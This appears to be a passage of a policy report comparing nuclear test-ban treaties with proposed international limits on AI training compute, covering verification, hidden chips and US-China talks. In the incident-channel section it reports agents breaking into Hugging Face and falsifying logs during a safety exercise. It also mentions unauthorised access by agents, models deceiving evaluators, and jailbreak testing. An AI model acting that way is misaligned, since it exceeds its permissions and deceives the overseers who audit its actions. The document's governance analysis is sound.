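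The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but they think that if the treaty only capped compute, developers could still use better methods to make models more capable.

### What the drafters take from the test bans

Scher and colleagues cite the TTBT as a precedent for a numerical cap, which they say avoids disputes over how to interpret vaguer wording. The 150-kiloton limit did avoid arguments about what counted as a large test, but American and Soviet officials argued for more than a decade about whether particular tests had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues also say that the treaty "at least somewhat" hindered the development of larger warheads. Their caution is fair, since both sides had tested many of the large warheads they wanted before the limit took effect.

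The main text of one draft agreement on AI chips would give governments 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility open to inspection. A slower alternative would start with clusters of more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, move to those of more than 10,000 in the next 30, and cover smaller ones after that, as inspectors became better at finding them. The drafters justify this alternative by comparing it to the LTBT, which they say left out underground tests because those were hard to detect.

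Underground tests were exempted partly because they were hard to detect, but also because the exemption suited the Joint Chiefs. A delay for smaller clusters could likewise become valuable to their owners, and the drafters acknowledge that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips. They also warn that a precedent can show that a mechanism is politically feasible without showing that it will work.

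### Starting with a warning system

The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed treaty, so they suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Other proposals start with similar measures but do not commit anyone to a later limit.

The main example is a channel through which the United States and China would tell each other about dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described how it might work. Each government would first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thinks the governments would probably use the channel if an AI agent, a program that carries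 out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to computers in either country.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. VOA cites a Reuters report of a similar incident, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity.

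This channel would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong, whereas Scher and colleagues want inspectors to approve a training run before it begins. The channel would also be much easier to accept, because it wouldn't require any company to train a smaller model.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed something between the two. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, he wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with continuing access to the training process. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. They would not need compute as a stand-in for capability, but the evaluators could find a capability only after it had begun to appear.

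China's rules give outside evaluators no such role. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the binding rules mainly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. A newer, nonbinding framework lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators and recommends that developers check safety during training.

### How would a limit be relaxed?

A cap on training compute would also block some useful AI, so before signing, governments would want to know how the cap might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this question for a cap like the one in the draft treaty, with China and the members of NATO as signatories. Governments would raise the cap in steps. Finke calls a condition for raising it a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition.

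He searched earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that named a specific achievement that would end the treaty. Most of their exit clauses are for states that want to leave before the treaty has served its purpose.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- accuracy: the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it;
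- sovereignty: a government can still find a way out if its view of the risks changes;
- verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met;
- precedent: similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

The ranking depends on what the governments believe. Finke assumes they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from AI. He therefore puts accuracy first because relaxing the limit too early would be dangerous and relaxing it too late would be expensive. He puts sovereignty second because he assumes no government could switch off another's chips, so a government that felt trapped might break the agreement.

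He then rates seven approaches:

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
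| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agree on the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Each proposal has an obvious weakness. Under a fixed-term limit, companies could spend the last months preparing for much larger training runs. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an AI incident on purpose, and a period without incidents under the limit would be little evidence of whether larger models are safe. A global AI project might become too powerful for governments to accept.

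Only progress in preparing for the risks gets a high rating for accuracy, but it is hard to define. It could include better safety research, stronger defences against cyberattacks and plans for mass unemployment. Finke describes one attempt to measure whether a model resists misuse, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful content. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. A government relying on the first result might have raised the limit too soon.

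Finke therefore recommends applying the limit from the start and agreeing on the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If governments had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A government could also leave early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one.

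Finke takes the idea of settling the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they restricted any chemicals. He would impose the restriction first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

Under both his plan and the draft treaty, limits loosen over time. Supporters of each further restriction on nuclear testing had to win a new agreement while testing continued. Under a strict AI limit, developers who wanted larger models would have to persuade governments to relax it. But governments would first have to accept that limit. Scher and colleagues suggest early stages that would tighten step by step, as the test bans did.

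The draft treaty's limits would stay in place unless both the United States and China agreed to raise them, whereas Finke's agreement would expire unless governments consented to extend it, even for two years. A government that wanted to train larger models could therefore let the agreement lapse by refusing every proposed condition. This would probably also make his plan easier to sign. Carter made a similar compromise when he cut his proposed test ban to three years, but he still failed to satisfy its opponents.

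### What governments have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

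American and Chinese officials held talks in September, just before Xi visited Washington. Roytburg (2026) calls these the first AI dialogue between the two countries and notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American government named the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue and scheduled its first talks for November. Bessent suggested it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

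On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings while the two continued to compete (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

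Bessent later said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was less specific. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

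None of these steps limits the size or capability of a model. Some AI companies have adopted their own safety policies tied to dangerous capabilities, and Finke suggests developing these into conditions for an international agreement.

### Do narrow agreements lead to restraint?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments can take early steps now and that these can lead to a full limit, because arms control has usually developed in stages. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help the American and Chinese governments understand the risks and build confidence. But he thinks the September agreement may be close to the most they can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

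The test-ban record only partly supports the first argument, since outside events usually explain the timing of the next agreement better than the previous treaty does. An incident channel could still help later negotiators. If both countries required companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo recommends, those negotiators would have rules and trained staff to build on, much as the CTBT's negotiators had the seismologists' network.

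Critics answer that modest commitments can make a race look responsible. In 2023 Siméon Campos, founder of the French AI safety group SaferAI, made a version of this argument about companies' "responsible scaling" policies, under which developers promise more precautions as their models become more capable. He said these policies understated the risks and let companies promise a lot while delivering little. In Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, Senator Richard Blumenthal worried that talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, which would help a competitor.

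The talks have not stopped the competition. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Trump has hardly used the talks as cover for rejecting limits, since he openly opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology in Shenzhen. Campos's charge would fit better if officials cited the talks as a reason to reject a binding limit, as American diplomats cited step-by-step negotiations on testing in 1990. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, does not want to wait for gradual progress. She has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

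Others doubt that any limit would work. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace in early 2026 but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised a narrower objection in 2024: compute thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her argument weakens the case for the draft treaty's numbers, which its authors call guesses, but applies much less to a limit based on capability.

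Scher and colleagues see a collective action problem in Musk's reasoning, with each company continuing because it expects the others to. They accept that stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They therefore want almost every country to join, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in the reluctant ones.

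## How far does the comparison between nuclear tests and AI training hold?

Nuclear testing is a useful guide to how inspectors might check a declared training run, and to how a partial limit pushes activity into areas it doesn't cover. It is a poor guide to finding undeclared runs, because a training run doesn't send out a signal the way an explosion does. The test bans also offer no precedent for a cap that permits more each year even though the number stays the same.

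### The case for optimism in 2023

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how governments had checked compliance with treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. It then considered hypothetical rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms built into the chips to show what they had done. Baker concluded that the problems of checking such rules would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, provided that governments developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers that let it grow.

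Baker had good reason to think secrecy was manageable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. He also roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as inspecting the world's civilian nuclear facilities, or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) budgeted about $150 million for that nuclear work in 2022.

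Baker's evidence for starting with a limited system is weaker. He worked backwards from the strongest nuclear inspection systems, which all grew out of weaker ones, but this does not show that weak systems usually grow. The consultative commissions of the TTBT and the PNET achieved almost nothing. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then every facility that a country declared. It began to look for secret facilities in the 1990s, after a serious failure in which Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Even then, each country had to accept the IAEA's new powers separately, and many had not done so by 2023.

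Baker's finding of no clear, prominent violation of the test bans also needs updating, because he wrote before the American accusations of February 2026 about very small explosions. The absence of known violations is weak evidence against cheating below the level that a monitoring system can detect.

### What later work changed

Two years later, Baker no longer relied on chip mechanisms alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, describes six largely separate ways to check large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

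Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. The technical methods could give stronger evidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment. Baker and his co-authors expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around the equipment.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which part of a chip inspection system would fail first as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, track new chips from the factory, and find existing chips that have been hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. The IAEA was also weak at finding what Iraq had hidden.

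### What can outsiders see?

A nuclear test itself produces the evidence that it took place. Baker found no AI equivalent even of the particles that escape from uranium enrichment plants. Outsiders can see a data centre's building, cooling equipment and power supply. From these they can estimate roughly how much computing it could do, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

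The largest data centres are easy to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are harder to identify because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

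The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from one analysis, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. A state that tried to conceal a data centre might be able to hide one above the limit, much as testing in an underground cavity can hide a larger nuclear explosion. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

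Whether this is good enough depends on the cap on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would ban those above 10^25, and the other two set the cap at 10^27. The table shows how long a run at each cap would take if every chip performed 10^15 operations a second, about the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

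| Cap | On 10,000 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About a day | About 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 12 days | About 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 3 years | About 32 years |

Satellites could therefore help police a cap of 10^27, because exceeding it in a reasonable time would require a very large site. They would be little help in policing a cap of 10^24. Small nuclear tests are also hard to detect, but seismologists could at least monitor the whole world for them at once, whereas AI inspectors would have to know where the chips were.

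Investigators would start with incomplete records. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has located data centres holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

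Monitors of AI training would also have less time than monitors of nuclear tests. A secret nuclear test is only one stage in building and deploying a new weapon, so other governments can still respond if they learn of it afterwards. A model can be copied as soon as it is trained, and Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Monitors would have to check the run while it was under way, which at the strictest cap could mean within days.

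### Companies, chips and civilian value

Governments carried out the nuclear tests, but private companies train most frontier models. A treaty would therefore depend on AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers, each with secrets to protect from competitors as well as from foreign governments. The IAEA's inspections of commercial reactors are a better precedent here than the test bans. During the NPT negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. An AI agreement would also have to treat American and Chinese companies alike.

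The chip industry gives governments a form of control that the test bans never used. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Governments could track new chips from these few factories or, as a last resort, halt production. Either measure would stop the number of untracked chips from growing, though it would not deal with the chips already in use.

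Civilian AI resembles peaceful nuclear explosions in that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. The PNET dealt with this by applying the same cap whatever the purpose, which could work for AI too. Inspectors would have to count computing operations, but would not have to decide whether a developer's intentions were peaceful.

Restricting AI would mean giving up far more, however. Governments eventually gave up peaceful nuclear explosions, but companies and the public already use general-purpose AI every day. Negotiators could not trade away its civilian uses as a side issue, and companies would press much harder for exemptions than those who wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosions did.

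Exemptions for peaceful uses would also carry more risk for AI than for nuclear tests. India called its 1974 nuclear explosion "peaceful", but the test still showed that India could build a working device. A large model trained for civilian customers also keeps any dangerous abilities it gained in training. But an explosion destroys the device, while a company or thief can copy a model and use it for something else the same day.

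Nuclear power is closer than nuclear testing to civilian AI in economic value. Governments wanted reactors, so they allowed them and had inspectors account for the uranium. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but they would also have to establish what software the chips had run, which, as Baker notes, was never required in nuclear arms control.

### A cap that loosens by itself

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap permits what once took

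cap × g^t

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 9 times | 9 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^26 |
| 50 times | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^29 |

The threefold rate is the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The others come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They assumed that

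C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the training compute, and b measures how good the training methods are. The value of k measures how much extra compute raises the score when the methods stay the same. Ho and his co-authors estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

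This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When the researchers looked only at the models with the most efficient training methods, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

There is also reason to doubt that any of these rates would continue under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from small models. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that others they could not test accounted for less than another factor of ten.

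They found that much of the missing progress came from improvements that help more in larger training runs. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they raised the performance target. If progress depends on ever larger runs, a cap on their size would also slow improvements in efficiency. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. A cap of 10^24 would also let developers keep most of the benefits of scale they have already found.

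The 150-kiloton limit did not loosen in this way, because a kiloton measures the energy that destroys a target, while FLOP measures one input to making a model. Weapon designers learned to do more under the limit, but it barred full-yield tests of large new warheads for as long as it applied. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would within three years allow models as capable as those that once took more than 200 times as much computing.

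Governments could lower the computing cap as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the cap when a new model matches an older one's test scores with less computing. They add that the cap would need a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The panel would need the power to act quickly, since the IAEA's experience suggests that changes that each country must ratify take years.

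A lower cap would be harder to enforce, though. To keep out the same models after three years, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 if compute requirements fell threefold a year, or to 4.6 × 10^21 if they fell sixfold. The second figure is below the level at which the draft treaty begins to monitor training. Sixteen H100s, the most the treaty would allow outside monitored sites, could finish a run of that size in just over three days. Falling compute requirements are therefore a more serious threat to a treaty than an outdated cap, because they could eventually make violations too small to detect.

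### Where would progress go instead?

When the LTBT banned tests in the open air, the Soviet Union moved its programme underground, where the United States was already testing regularly. AI developers also have legal alternatives ready before any cap exists. They can train a finished model further for particular skills (post-training), let it do more computing each time it answers a question, or look for more efficient algorithms.

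Recent progress has come partly from these methods. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread rapidly from late 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

The same research suggests roughly how much progress would continue under a cap. The frontier capability score has been rising by about 0.55 a year. With training compute held constant, better methods alone could raise it by about 0.3 a year, though the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. A freeze on training compute might therefore cut the pace of improvement by nearly half, or by much more or much less. The estimate does not separate better training from extra computing when models are used, because many of the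 scores come from models that reasoned at length. Even so, a cap might restrain AI more than the LTBT restrained testing, since the three original parties went on testing at roughly their earlier pace.

The shift underground ended most of the fallout that people had protested against, but a shift from larger training runs to better algorithms would not by itself make AI any safer. Using more computing to produce each answer is a partial exception. The added cost of each answer limits how many copies of a model can work at full strength, and the computing takes place on chips that inspectors might be able to monitor.

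The proposals cover these alternatives unevenly. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four caps, and only the one from Scher and colleagues sets a numerical limit on post-training. Another would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. Two would limit a data centre's processing speed, which could restrict the use of models as well as their training. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody has yet worked out how much such restrictions would slow the fall in computing needs.

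A cap on training would also leave existing models in use, as the test bans left existing warheads. AI companies would therefore have reason to hurry to finish large runs before the deadline, as governments did with tests before the 150-kiloton limit and the CTBT. Companies could keep improving their models afterwards, whereas stored warheads gradually age.

### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

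Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement that requires advance notice of every training run above a certain size. He argues that its main problems would make one another worse:

1. A government fears that monitoring will expose secrets, such as how quickly it could assemble computing power in a crisis, so it restricts what monitors can see.
2. With less information, the other side is less sure that it is complying.
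3. Opponents at home use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the first government becomes more reluctant.

Better verification technology might not help, because software that detects a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a company handed them over. A government would have to consider what a rival might learn from the stored records years later, with better AI.

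The argument over inspections before 1963 partly fits this description, because the Soviet Union feared spying and the United States demanded certainty. But better seismology helped to persuade the United States to ask for fewer inspections, the opposite of what Daley's argument predicts. Political decisions eased the dispute in the talks of 1977 to 1980 and again under Gorbachev, without any technical solution to the problem of secrecy.

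The IAEA's experience is also more encouraging than Daley's argument implies. In a 1998 history that Baker quotes, the agency said it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970. But the agency was describing its own record, and a leak may do less harm to the owner of a reactor design than to an AI company whose most valuable product is a file.

Daley assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, and he accepts that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join. His two-country example leaves out other states with chips and data centres. He uses arms control as a guide to verification methods but doubts that the strategic situation is the same, because some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality. He does not measure how strongly each problem affects the next, so his argument is more useful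 as a warning to treaty designers than as a forecast.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should report whether a run complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected side should be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle rather than end it.

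### What would joint trials test?

The Group of Scientific Experts held its first two worldwide trials seven years apart, which would be far too long a gap for AI. Even if the computing needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of more than 2,000 in that time. Daley proposes short cycles of trials, beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises, to find out what each monitoring method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

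Baker and colleagues list many of the unsolved technical problems and recommend pilot programmes, along with attempts by skilled teams to defeat the equipment. With Daley's questions, their list suggests several trials:

- **Measurement.** A developer trains a model with a known amount of computing. American and Chinese teams estimate the amount from power readings and network data, then compare their answers, as the two superpowers did with explosions in 1988.
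- **Deception.** One team runs undeclared work on a declared group of chips, and another tries to notice.
- **Leakage.** A third team receives only the monitoring results and tries to work out the developer's secrets.
- **Search.** Analysts look for data centres of known sizes in an agreed area, to show how detection changes below 10 megawatts.
- **Efficiency.** Every few months, developers try to match a fixed set of test scores with less computing, which would give governments a measured rate for revising a cap.

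Some of this work would be useful even without a treaty, as the seismologists' work was, which helped to keep governments in their group. Many chips already have security features that could support verification, because their owners want protection from hackers. The results would need more careful handling than earthquake records, since a full report on where detection failed would also help cheats. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of error.

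An AI group could make itself acceptable, as the seismologists did, by keeping its subject narrow and studying only the size of training runs. But then it would learn nothing about post-training or the computing used to run models, and negotiators might later find that methods for monitoring these were undeveloped, as the CTBT's negotiators did with the detection of radioactive gases. Governments could also use the trials as a reason to postpone any limit, as the Reagan administration did with its demand for better yield measurements. Publishing an end date for each trial would make that harder.

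### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from nuclear testing | Does it apply to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A partial limit moves activity into whatever remains legal | Carries over | Developers already have several other ways to improve models |
| States hurry to finish their work before a deadline | Carries over | A model trained in time would remain in use |
| Each side can check the other from outside | Fails for strict caps | Small data centres look ordinary, and no signal shows what the chips are doing |
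| Foreign teams can measure a declared event without learning its secrets | With changes | Engineers have not yet proved the equipment |
| One cap for all purposes avoids disputes over intent | With changes | The cap would block much more civilian work |
| A numerical limit can stay the same for years | Fails | The same computing produces better models each year |
| Detection after the event is soon enough | Fails | Someone can copy a model as soon as training ends |
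| Scientists can develop shared methods before governments agree | With changes | Trials would have to take months instead of years |
| Promises to the laboratories can win support for a limit | With changes | AI companies depend on customers and investors |

American presidents won support for test bans by promising the weapons laboratories other work. A government could offer AI companies research contracts or access to public computing, but that would hardly replace the income they expected from larger models. They might care more about a guarantee that every competitor would face the same cap. The government should avoid promising them complete freedom to improve models by other means, because that would be the equivalent of the Limited Test Ban's exemption for underground tests.
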